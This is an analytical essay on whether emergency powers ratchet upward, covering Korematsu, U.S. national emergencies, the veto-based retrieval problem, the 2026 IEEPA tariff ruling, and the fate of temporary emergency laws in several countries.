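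*Military Tribunals and Legal Culture* (Goldsmith and Sunstein, 2002) compares the reactions to two presidents' use of military commissions. The press, the legal academy and Congress widely praised the commission that Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1942 to try eight Nazi agents who had entered the country to commit sabotage. They fiercely criticised George W. Bush's order of November 2001, which set up military commissions for terrorists. According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, the eventual rules for Bush's tribunals contained more safeguards than Roosevelt's had.

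As Tushnet summarises them, Goldsmith and Sunstein explain the difference between 1942 and 2001 by saying that Americans had become more sceptical of government and more concerned for the rights of the accused. Such broad cultural changes may owe little to earlier emergencies. The public in 1942 also didn't know that one of the saboteurs had gone to the authorities himself, or that they had done nothing for several days before announcing the arrests as a triumph for the FBI. Officials chose a military trial because they feared a public one would expose this, so part of the difference may reflect what people knew at the time.

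Tushnet thinks the learning is real but narrow, because lawyers tend to prevent an exact repetition of the last mistake and officials then make a new one. Francis Biddle, attorney general for most of the Second World War, recalled that his predecessor, Robert Jackson, could not forget the raids on radicals in 1920. Biddle was anxious to avoid the harmful state laws of the First World War. Yet both men served in an administration that interned Japanese Americans. The civil liberties lawyer David Cole, whom Tushnet quotes, wrote more harshly that after 2001 the government had learned from history only how to disguise that it was repeating past mistakes.

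The detention of two American citizens after 2001 supports both readings. The Bush administration first claimed that no court could review such detentions, then accepted very deferential review. Tushnet could not distinguish the administration's legal position from Roosevelt's, but he found its conduct more restrained. He acknowledged that lawyers always cite the same few episodes, and that a study of every period of serious threat might show a far more random pattern.

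### *Korematsu* as precedent

The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States*, by six votes to three, on 18 December 1944, a date that Vladeck (2025) calls an ignominious anniversary for the Court in *Bonus 197*. Jackson, by then a justice, dissented. He expected the military order to end with the emergency, but thought that a judicial opinion approving it would last, and that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need. Bradley (2013) raises the same concern about emergency authority in general. If Jackson was right, precedent is one of the missing mechanisms, as Higgs's ranking of court decisions implies.

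The later history of *Korematsu* supports him only in part. The government has not carried out another mass internment based on ancestry. The Court also wrote in *Korematsu* that courts must give the "most rigid scrutiny" to laws that restrict a single racial group, and it cited that passage in 1967 when it struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* had been wrong from the start. But he did so in an opinion upholding President Donald Trump's limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the majority was repeating the old decision's logic.

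The saboteurs' case is better evidence for Jackson's warning. The Supreme Court approved Roosevelt's commission in 1942, and Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had pressed for that result, later called it "not a happy precedent". The precedent was still available nearly sixty years later, when Bush issued his order. The Court ruled against Bush's commissions in 2006, and Congress then authorised new ones by statute.

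### What the two sides would have to agree on

Both sides could accept all of this history and still disagree, because they compare the present with different baselines. The year 2002 looks like a loss of liberty compared with 2000 but a gain compared with 1942. Neither comparison shows how much power the danger justified, which is what Vermeule would want to know.

They would also have to choose what to count. Tushnet discusses an early draft by the political scientists Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Gary King, who examined Supreme Court rights cases from 1941 to 1999. In cases that made the front page of *The New York Times*, people who alleged a violation won 60.4 per cent of the time in wartime and 56.3 per cent in peacetime, not a significant difference. Tushnet objects that such a count gives *Korematsu* no more weight than a 1943 ruling in favour of people convicted for anti-war statements.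 It also treats a 1965 decision on contraception as a wartime victory for liberty. The study published in 2005 reported that the justices did curtail rights more often in crises, but only in cases unrelated to the war. Counting people detained would give a different answer, as would counting citizens and foreigners separately, since a government can expand one group's liberties while restricting the other's.

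The remaining question is how to treat a precedent that later judges have repudiated. If a precedent counts until the Court repudiates it, *Korematsu* was part of the ratchet for more than seventy years. The period is shorter if a precedent counts only while officials could realistically have relied on it, though nobody can say exactly when that stopped being realistic. Under the social-learning account, the decision is a gain for liberty because regret over it has made another internment harder to propose.

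## Who must act to end an American national emergency

Posner and Vermeule object that the ratchet theory does not explain what would stop executive power from falling after a crisis. In the United States, the president's veto may prevent this. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority of each house, but if the president wants to keep it, Congress needs two thirds of each house to take it back. This asymmetry is the *retrieval problem*. How much it explains depends on how often Congress has wanted a power back and failed to get it. The best evidence is the record of declared national emergencies, whose legal basis goes back to a 1917 statute.

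### One statute from 1917 to 1977

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt used the power over gold and foreign currency in section 5(b) to close the banks on 6 March 1933. His legal basis was weak, because Congress had written the section for wartime and the country had been at peace for fourteen years. Three days later Congress approved what he had done and amended the section to cover any national emergency the president declared.

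In 1941 Congress widened the section again and let the president "regulate" imports. Harry Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in December 1950, and it stayed in force after the fighting ended. In January 1968 Lyndon Johnson relied on that emergency to limit American companies' investment abroad, although his concern was the outflow of dollars, not Korea.

Richard Nixon, also worried about the dollar, declared a new emergency on 15 August 1971 and put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he first cited two trade statutes, and the government turned to the Act of 1917 only to defend the surcharge in court. The surcharge lasted less than five months, and exceptions reduced the effective rate to 4.8 per cent. But an appeals court upheld it under the 1917 Act in 1975, so a law against trading with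 wartime enemies had supported a tax on imports from friendly countries. In 1977 a House committee wrote that successive presidents had turned section 5(b) "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917".

This history fits Higgs's account of powers that pass from one crisis to the next. Presidents had help from Congress, though, which voted to enlarge the section in 1933 and again in 1941.

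In 1973 a special Senate committee led by Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican, found four national emergencies still in effect: Roosevelt's from 1933, Truman's from 1950, and two of Nixon's, over a postal strike in 1970 and the dollar in 1971. Together they let the president use about 470 provisions of federal law. The country had been in a state of emergency for forty years without anyone choosing to keep it there, and no law had required anyone to decide whether to end it.

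The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended most of the powers that rested on the old emergencies, after a two-year delay. It also set rules for new emergencies. The president must declare an emergency publicly and name the statutes he means to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he gives notice that he is continuing it, which he can do without Congress's approval. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it.

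Congress at first left section 5(b) out of this reform. In 1977 it limited the section to wartime, except for controls already in place, and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime. Under IEEPA, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

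The two laws were a substantial rollback. Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter signed them even though they limited the presidency, so Congress did not need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. Both laws were signed soon after Watergate and the Vietnam War, when distrust of presidents was unusually strong. But IEEPA reused much of the wording of section 5(b), including the phrase about regulating imports, which Donald Trump relied on in 2025 to impose tariffs on almost every country.

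### How *Chadha* gave the president a veto

The Act of 1976 also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. This was a form of *legislative veto*, in which Congress delegated a power but reserved the right to cancel particular uses of it.

The Supreme Court ruled against the device in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. The immigration authorities had decided to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired, but the House of Representatives reversed their decision by a resolution that it passed alone, as a statute allowed. The Court held that a resolution that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so both houses must pass it and the president must have the chance to veto it. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency passes both houses but never reaches the president.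 In 1985 Congress therefore amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any bill.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress would now have to either refuse to delegate, which would mean writing laws for every contingency, or give up its lawmaking role to the executive. His argument assumes that Congress would have used the legislative veto. Congress had not used it against either of the emergencies that Carter declared under the Act, but these are a poor test because both involved sanctions on Iran while it was holding American hostages.

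### The votes needed

The table assumes that all 435 representatives and all 100 senators vote.

| Action | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law that gives the president a power | 218 | 51 |
| Declare an emergency under that law | 0 | 0 |
| End the emergency, before *Chadha* | 218 | 51 |
| End the emergency now, if the president signs | 218 | 51 |
| End the emergency now, if the president vetoes | 290 | 67 |

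Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate. That is 72 more votes than a simple majority in the House and 16 more in the Senate. A president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going even if the other 66 and every member of the House want to end it.

The Senate's rules narrow the gap a little. Opponents can usually hold up an ordinary bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so a new grant of power may need 60 votes in practice. Resolutions to end an emergency have a fast track that avoids this 60-vote requirement.

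A president can also veto a bill that gives him a power, and Congress would then need the same 290 House and 67 Senate votes to pass it. Powers are harder to take back than to grant because presidents rarely refuse a power and often resist losing one. This difference disappears when a president doesn't want an emergency, since he can end it by himself. It also depends on the president having a veto. In Britain, the House of Commons refused to continue the income tax in 1816 by a majority of 37, and ministers had no veto to save it. The retrieval problem could therefore produce a ratchet in the United States, but it can't explain a general one.

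The clearest example is the emergency Trump declared at the southern border in February 2019. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, and Trump vetoed that too. The emergency lasted until January 2021, when Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president.

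Such cases are rare because Congress has seldom tried. Both houses ignored their duty to consider each emergency every six months, and neither voted on ending one until 2019. The House can also avoid a vote by simple majority, which stops a resolution before the president could veto it. In March 2025 it adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count towards the deadline for voting on emergencies Trump had declared that February.

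### What became of 91 emergencies

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act of 1976 by June 2026, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Based on the list's status notes, 34 of them had formally ended. Another four, including the 2009 swine flu emergency, appear never to have been formally ended or continued, so they should have lapsed on their first anniversaries under the one-year rule.

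That leaves 53. Presidents had renewed 44 of these for the current year, and three were less than a year old. The list shows no renewal for the other six, but at least some of them extended earlier emergencies, so a renewal of the original probably covered them. Between 47 and 53 were therefore in force.

The median age of the 47 emergencies was about 11 years, or seven and a half counting the other six. Twelve were more than 20 years old. Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025, and by June 2026 it had lasted more than 46 years.

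The 34 emergencies that ended lasted a median of between four and five years, which looks much closer to the temporary use Congress had in mind. But new emergencies replaced some of them. A November 1994 order on weapons of mass destruction revoked two earlier emergencies and declared a new one, which is still in force. Presidents also declared six emergencies to maintain export controls when the ordinary statute had lapsed.

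Presidents ended 32 of the 34, and one of the others lapsed. Bill Clinton had declared it in 2000 to protect Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and it expired in June 2013 because Barack Obama did not renew it. The expiry took away no authority, because Obama had declared a replacement a year earlier that protected the same property. Officials may not treat the renewal deadline very strictly. The Brennan Center notes that a third Iranian emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. Presidents have kept renewing it since.

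Congress has ended only one national emergency, the Covid-19 emergency declared in March 2020. In early 2023 the House voted 229 to 197 for a joint resolution to end it, and the Senate voted 68 to 23. The House majority was well short of two thirds, so Biden could have blocked the resolution with a veto. He opposed it but signed it on 10 April, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. So in fifty years Congress has never ended an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

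### Whether sanctions programmes count as a ratchet

Most of these emergencies are sanctions programmes. Of the 44 that presidents had renewed, 28 have titles that refer to blocking property, prohibiting transactions or imposing sanctions. About five more, such as the restrictions on North Korea, do similar things under vaguer titles. The remaining 11 or so include export controls, the border emergency and the military emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 2001.

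A sanctions programme may last simply because the dispute behind it has not ended. Congress has also passed laws requiring sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Russia, so its failure to end the emergencies involving those countries probably reflects agreement with the president. The number of emergencies is also a poor measure of a president's authority. IEEPA let Carter freeze foreign property in 1980, when two emergencies were open, and Trump had the same power in 2026, when about fifty were open. The increase shows that presidents have used the power against more targets.

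Still, Congress wrote IEEPA for unusual and extraordinary threats, and presidents now use it as an ordinary foreign policy tool. In his opinion in the tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites a finding that each year since 1990 they have issued about 4.5 executive orders under it and declared about 1.5 new emergencies. The sanctions record is fair evidence that an emergency power has become routine, but weak evidence that each crisis leaves the president with more authority than the last. A more demanding test is whether a president can use an old grant of power for a purpose that Congress never discussed, as Trump tried to do with tariffs.

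### The tariff case of 2026

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and announced duties of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 per cent on most goods from China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and imposed duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Small businesses and twelve states sued and won in the lower courts, but those courts suspended their rulings during the appeal, so importers kept paying the duties.

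On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Act lists nine things a president may do to imports and exports, such as "block" and "prohibit", and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government relied on the word "regulate", but could name no other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. No earlier president had read IEEPA as giving a power to raise revenue.

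The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether this reading needed the support of a special rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the *major questions doctrine*. Under this doctrine, the executive must show clear authorisation from Congress before it uses a power of great economic or political importance. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough.

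In a passage that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts wrote that the government's reading of the law would let the president gain the power to impose tariffs by declaring an emergency that no court could review. Only a veto-proof majority in Congress, he wrote, could then restrain the president.

Gorsuch used the same problem to justify the doctrine. He compared Congress to an employer whose agent oversteps. A private employer can withdraw the agent's authority, but the president can veto Congress's attempt to withdraw his. Gorsuch argued that once a court reads a doubtful statute in the president's favour, Congress may find it almost impossible to recover the power. He warned of a "continual and permanent accretion of power in the hands of one man". His argument is strongest as a comparison of two possible mistakes. If judges read a statute too narrowly, Congress can pass a clearer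 one by simple majority, and the president will gladly sign it. If they read it too broadly, Congress may need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto.

Barrett agreed with the result but objected to this use of the doctrine. She asked why judges should get in the way if the Constitution allows Congress to give the president a power. She thought judges should look for the most natural reading of a statute, rather than prefer a weaker one because they want Congress to make the big decisions. Her objection is strong where Congress did grant the power. Gorsuch's argument helps with doubtful cases, but judges cannot use it to establish that a case is doubtful.

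According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Brett Kavanaugh argued in a dissent joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito that a tariff is a normal means of regulating imports, and that lawyers have understood it that way since the founding. He also argued that Congress must have known what IEEPA's words could mean, because it passed the act only two years after the appeals court upheld Nixon's surcharge under the same words. The majority replied that a single, limited ruling from a specialised court could not settle the meaning of the phrase. Nixon's surcharge lasted less than five months, but the ruling upholding it gave three justices an argument for a much larger power half a century later. This is some support for Higgs's view that court decisions are the most valuable legacy of a crisis.

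Trump ended the tariffs on the day of the ruling, but in a separate order that day he continued to suspend the duty exemption for small parcels. The Brennan Center records that he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year on 24 March. He could no longer use it for tariffs, but it still gave him IEEPA's other powers over foreign trade. Kavanaugh thought Trump could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes. Those statutes have tighter conditions, and one limits duties to 15 per cent and 150 days.

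The case shows that courts can take back part of a power without a vote in Congress. This took about a year and depended on a dispute over what the statute meant. If Congress had included the word "duties" in 1977, the lawsuit would probably have failed, and the veto would have protected the tariffs. But the ruling binds later presidents, whereas Biden's decision to end the border emergency did not stop Trump from declaring it again on his first day back in office.

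### Control over money

Congress can restrain the president without ending an emergency. Gorsuch acknowledged that it could use its control over spending to influence how the president uses a power, or to persuade him not to veto a bill withdrawing that power. Congress has the advantage here because annual spending laws expire by default. The president needs both houses to pass new ones, so a simple majority in either house can block them.

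This worked against Nixon in 1973. Congress attached a ban on bombing Cambodia to a spending bill, and he vetoed it. The House voted 241 to 173 to override the veto, 35 votes short of two thirds. But the government needed new funds for the financial year that began on 1 July, and a simple majority could refuse to approve them. Nixon therefore accepted a compromise that cut off money for combat in Indochina from 15 August.

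Withholding funds is most useful against powers that are expensive to exercise, such as fighting a war. Freezing a bank account costs very little, and a tariff brings money in. Congress could still ban spending on enforcing such measures, but to make the president sign the ban it might have to hold up money for unrelated services, and voters might blame Congress for the disruption. A president can also use an emergency to get around a refusal of funds. Trump declared the border emergency in 2019 after Congress had given him much less than he wanted for a wall, and he used it to redirect $3.6 billion from military construction projects.

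## Temporary emergency laws that lapsed and those that became permanent

A national emergency in the United States expires after a year unless the president renews it, but the president can do so by sending Congress a notice, so the deadline seldom ends one. A sunset clause is a stronger limit when the legislature must vote to renew the powers. Such clauses have ended some emergency powers on time, but legislatures have renewed others for decades and then made them permanent.

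The table follows nine emergency powers from the crisis that produced them to 2026.

| Power | Crisis | First term | What happened next | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act, 1922 | Violence after the partition of Ireland | One year | Yearly renewals to 1928, one five-year renewal, no end date from 1933 | Ended in 1973 |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, 1974 | Irish republican bombings | Six months | Six-monthly, then yearly renewals; new Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989 | Most powers permanent under the Terrorism Act 2000 |
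| France's state of emergency, 2015 | Paris attacks | Twelve days | Six extensions, to 1 November 2017 | Four powers permanent in narrower form |
| Israel's state of emergency, 1948 | War of independence | None | Renewals at least yearly since the 1990s | In force |
| British identity cards, 1939 | Second World War | Until the government declared the emergency over | No renewal needed | Ended in February 1952 |
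| British detention without trial, 1939 | Second World War | One year, for the parent Act | Yearly renewals | Ended in May 1945 |
| American price controls, 1942 | Second World War | To June 1943 | Three extensions, a lapse of 25 days, one more extension | Most ended in November 1946 |
| Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | To the end of 2005 | Fourteen permanent from 2006, two renewed until March 2020 | Fourteen in force, two lapsed |
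| Authorisations for war against Iraq, 1991 and 2002 | Gulf War and Iraq War | None | No renewal needed | Ended in December 2025 |

### What an expiry date changes

An expiry date shifts the burden of passing a law from the people who want to end a power to those who want to keep it. In the United States, ending a power that has no expiry date may also mean overriding a veto. American price controls, for example, were due to expire at the end of June 1946, and President Harry Truman wanted to keep them. He could have vetoed a repeal, but he needed Congress to pass an extension. Congress sent him one so weak that he vetoed it, and the controls lapsed the next day. Consumer prices rose by almost 6 per cent in July. Truman accepted a new law on 25 July, but he gave up most of the controls that November.

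Congress's two authorisations for war against Iraq had no expiry date. In January 2020 Donald Trump's administration cited the 2002 authorisation to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad, although the Iraqi government it was aimed at had fallen in 2003. The Senate voted 66 to 30 in March 2023 to repeal both authorisations, but the House did not take up the bill. Congress repealed them in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The 2001 authorisation against those responsible for the September 11 attacks also has no expiry date and is still in force.

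A fixed expiry date also takes effect whether or not officials want to discuss the power, whereas a power that lasts "for the emergency" continues until somebody declares the emergency over. In December 1950 a London motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show a policeman his wartime identity card, arguing that the emergency had ended with the war. The judges held that the law was still in force because the government had never formally declared the emergency over, though the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime security measure in routine work. A new Conservative government abolished the cards in February 1952. Part of the registration system survived because the National Health Service had adopted its numbers for patients. Parliament created new identity cards in 2006 and abolished them in 2010, and in 2025 the government announced a digital identity scheme to control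 illegal working.

A fixed end date can fall at a bad moment. On 14 July 2016 the French president, François Hollande, announced that the state of emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, Parliament extended the emergency for six months.

An expiry date should also make the government present evidence, since it has to persuade the legislature again, but this depends on what legislators can learn. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let investigators demand business records, and the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Congress renewed the section in 2011, when few people outside government knew of the programme and many members of Congress had not been briefed on it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed it in June 2013. At the next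 deadline, in June 2015, the section lapsed for a day before Congress revived it with a ban on bulk collection. Opponents were able to use that deadline to get a narrower law because they now knew how the government was using the section.

### How temporary laws hardened

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act in April 1922. It let the Minister of Home Affairs take whatever steps he thought necessary to keep the peace, make further regulations, and delegate all these powers to a police officer. He could also forbid inquests, and courts could order whipping for firearms offences. Section 12 kept the Act in force "for one year and no longer, unless Parliament otherwise determines" (CAIN Web Service, *Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act (Northern Ireland), 1922*, 1922).

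Northern Ireland's parliament renewed the Special Powers Act yearly until 1928, then for five years, and in 1933 extended it without limit. William Whitelaw, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland in 1972, listed these renewals in a written answer, printed in Hansard's *Special Powers Act*. By 1925 the violence had fallen sharply. Nationalist members who had boycotted the parliament were starting to take their seats, and they objected at every renewal. The government reportedly made the Act permanent to avoid the yearly argument. If so, it removed the sunset clause because the clause was prompting debate.

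The power to intern people without trial then went mostly unused until the 1950s, when ministers used it against an Irish Republican Army (IRA) campaign. They used it again in 1971. Of the 1,981 people interned between then and 1975, only 107 were loyalists. The British Parliament repealed the Act in 1973, after taking over the government of Northern Ireland, but the replacement kept detention without trial and added trials without a jury for terrorist offences. Some trials without a jury continue under a 2007 law, which Parliament has repeatedly renewed for two years at a time.

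IRA bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs on 21 November 1974. Within eight days, the British Parliament had passed a temporary Act that let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days and let the Home Secretary expel people from Great Britain to Northern Ireland. The Act had to be renewed every six months. The 1976 Act extended this to a year, and the 1984 Act added a five-year limit, after which ministers would need a new bill to keep the powers. The 1989 Act kept the yearly vote but dropped the five-year limit. The Labour Party, in opposition, voted against renewal for more than a decade from 1983, but a Labour government put most of the powers into permanent law in the Terrorism Act 2000.

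The British powers have lasted for decades, and ministers have used them against new dangers. The 1974 Act banned only the IRA. By 2001 its successor covered international terrorism, and in July 2025 ministers used it to ban Palestine Action, a protest group that damages property and has challenged the ban in court.

A renewal vote could still remove a power. A Labour government let the power to expel people lapse in 1998 and left it out of the permanent Act. The limit on detention before charge rose from seven days in 1974 to 14 in 2003 and 28 in 2006, but Parliament had made the last increase subject to yearly renewal. In January 2011 a new government let that increase lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days. The rollback was partial, because 14 days is twice the 1974 limit. The increases up to 2006 fit Gross's argument that emergency measures come to seem normal.

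France narrowed its emergency powers as it made them permanent. After gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the government used a 1955 law, written for the war in Algeria, that allows a state of emergency for twelve days without a parliamentary vote. Parliament extended the state of emergency six times. Two days before it ended, a new law put four of its main powers into ordinary legislation: setting up security zones, closing places of worship, restricting the movements of suspects, and searching homes. The restrictions on movement were looser than house arrest, and searches needed a judge's approval. These four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

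The 1955 law also remains available. When riots broke out in the French Pacific territory of New Caledonia in May 2024, the government used it to declare an emergency there and let the emergency expire after the initial twelve days. In another crisis, an emergency under the same law lasted nearly two years.

Israel's provisional legislature declared a state of emergency in May 1948, four days after independence. The emergency had no end date until a 1992 constitutional law limited each declaration to a year. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has renewed it ever since. In 1999 a civil rights group asked the Supreme Court to end the emergency. The Court declined in 2012, partly because the government was gradually rewriting the laws that depended on it. Some of those laws concern detention, but others let ministers regulate ordinary goods and services. All of them would lose their legal basis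 if the Knesset refused a renewal, so even members who think the emergency has gone on too long have a reason to renew it.

### Why renewal is often routine

The Israeli case suggests that legislators routinely renew temporary powers partly because officials build other arrangements on them. Legislators may also fear blame. If they let a security power expire and an attack follows, voters may hold them responsible, whereas nobody can show that a renewed power was unnecessary. The power may also mainly burden people with few votes. The Ulster Unionist Party governed Northern Ireland for the whole life of its parliament, and the government used the Special Powers Act mainly against the nationalist minority, who could complain every year but lacked the votes to end it.

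The form of the renewal vote also matters. British MPs could accept or reject an order renewing the 1974 Act and its successors but could not amend it, so an MP who disliked one power had to choose between keeping it and losing the rest.

These pressures also affect how much protection repeated votes provide. Suppose a legislature has a 95 per cent chance of renewing a power each year, and each vote is independent of the last. The chance that the power survives 20 votes is

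0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Even a weak yearly check, such as a vote with a 95 per cent chance of renewing the power, would end most emergency powers within two decades if the votes were independent. They are not independent, because the same party may hold a majority throughout and the same laws may depend on the power each time. A legislature that has renewed a power ten times is therefore more than 95 per cent likely to renew it again.

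Requiring a second chamber's approval may not be an effective safeguard against this. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classes 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful, including emergencies that governments kept going beyond the constitutional time limit. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the rules, although *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the opposite for the pandemic. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them. This may only be because a constitution with more rules gives a government more to break, but a required vote does little if a government can skip it without consequences.

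### When expiry dates have worked

Britain's wartime detention power ended even though it affected only a small, unpopular group. Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary hold people without trial if he thought them a danger, and he used it on more than 1,800 people, many of them British fascists. Every year, Parliament had to renew the Act that authorised the regulation. By 1943, when Prime Minister Winston Churchill called such detention "in the highest degree odious", the government had released most of the detainees. It revoked the regulation the day after victory in Europe. In 2001, Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. It ended that power in 2005, after the country's highest court ruled that it breached human rights.

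Wartime controls probably lapsed partly because the end of a war is easy to recognise, and partly because rationing, price controls and identity cards annoyed most of the population, as the income tax had annoyed its payers in 1816. Terrorism has no comparably clear end, and most people are never directly affected by the powers used against it.

A temporary power can also lapse because legislators disagree about how to renew it, even if no majority has voted to abolish it. In March 2020 the two remaining temporary provisions of the PATRIOT Act expired, along with a related power, added in 2004, to watch suspected foreign terrorists who belonged to no group. The House and the Senate each passed a bill to revive them, but the bills differed, and Trump threatened a veto. The House dropped the matter. Congress has not restored the powers, though investigators could still use them in cases that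 had begun before the deadline. Congress had made fourteen other provisions of the act permanent in 2006, so those did not need renewal.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

These cases don't show how often temporary laws become permanent, because historians and campaigners write about laws like the Special Powers Act, which lasted and did harm. Few people write about a regulation that lapsed after six months. For example, Britain's Parliament passed a temporary law in 1939 against an IRA bombing campaign and let the law lapse in the 1950s. It is now mentioned mostly as the predecessor of the 1974 Act, and would hardly be mentioned at all if there had been no bombings in the 1970s.

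The bias can also run the other way, because a law may appear to have lapsed completely when some of its powers continue under another law. India let an anti-terrorism law of 1985 expire in 1995, passed another in 2002 and repealed that one in 2004. Counting these as two successful rollbacks overstates how much authority the government lost, because Parliament moved several of the second law's provisions into an older permanent statute that same year. American price controls also partly survived, because New York State took over federal rent control in the early 1950s and some apartments are still under it.

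A fair estimate of how often temporary powers become permanent would follow every such power granted in a given period, including any replacement, for a fixed number of years. The list of American national emergencies comes close to this, but only for one statute. Cross-country research has a broader sample because it starts with constitutions or declarations rather than notorious laws, but it usually does not follow individual powers after an emergency ends.

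### What constitutions allow

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, compared 351 past and present constitutions on 31 features. About nine in ten countries now have constitutional rules for emergencies. In 1979, slightly under 19 per cent of the 153 constitutions in one survey both limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature's approval to extend it. By 2017 the proportion was 35.9 per cent.

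Other changes made emergencies easier to declare. Among constitutions with emergency rules, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2017. Constitutions also came to permit more grounds for declaring one, especially natural disasters.

Countries rarely remove emergency rules from their constitutions. Only 17 have done so, and all but Austria later restored them. Even Austria may not be an exception. An early draft of *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2015) notes that two clauses of its present constitution could count as emergency rules. This pattern is limited evidence of a ratchet, because a rule that lets a government declare an emergency is dormant until it is used, and constitutions tend to keep clauses of every kind.

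Bjørnskov and Voigt compare the rules by scoring each constitution from 0 to 1 on six questions and averaging the scores into an index. Three questions concern how easily a government can declare an emergency, and three concern what it gains by declaring one.

They then tested whether these powers help in natural disasters, which governments do not cause and so cannot easily invent as a pretext. The sample had up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. In simplified form, the regression was

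ln(deaths) = α + β·ln(people affected) + γ·(emergency powers) + controls

The controls included income, population and the form of government. If emergency powers saved lives, γ would be negative. γ was positive for the questions about what a government gains, meaning that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference overall.

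The study tentatively attributes the deaths to governments misusing their emergency powers. This is harder to accept because the pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, declarations should have made a difference. Countries that write strong emergency powers into their constitutions may also be worse at disaster relief for reasons the controls missed. The study is better evidence that such powers do not reliably save lives than that they cause deaths.

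For terrorism, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world*, summarise their earlier finding that governments frequently abuse emergency rules to increase repression. Neither result shows that the repression outlasts the emergency, which the ratchet thesis requires.

### Emergencies and the decline of democracy

The most direct evidence on lasting political damage comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It used data from the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, which asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries' institutions. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 per cent.

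These are relative increases. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), by the same two researchers, summarises their first edition, which covered 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown and allowed for influences such as economic development and inequality. With so few cases, a change in the coding or the statistical model could shift the estimate substantially, as the difference between the editions suggests. The article also reports that 86 per cent of declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. Without the same figure for declines that had no emergency, it is hard to say how much the emergency contributed.

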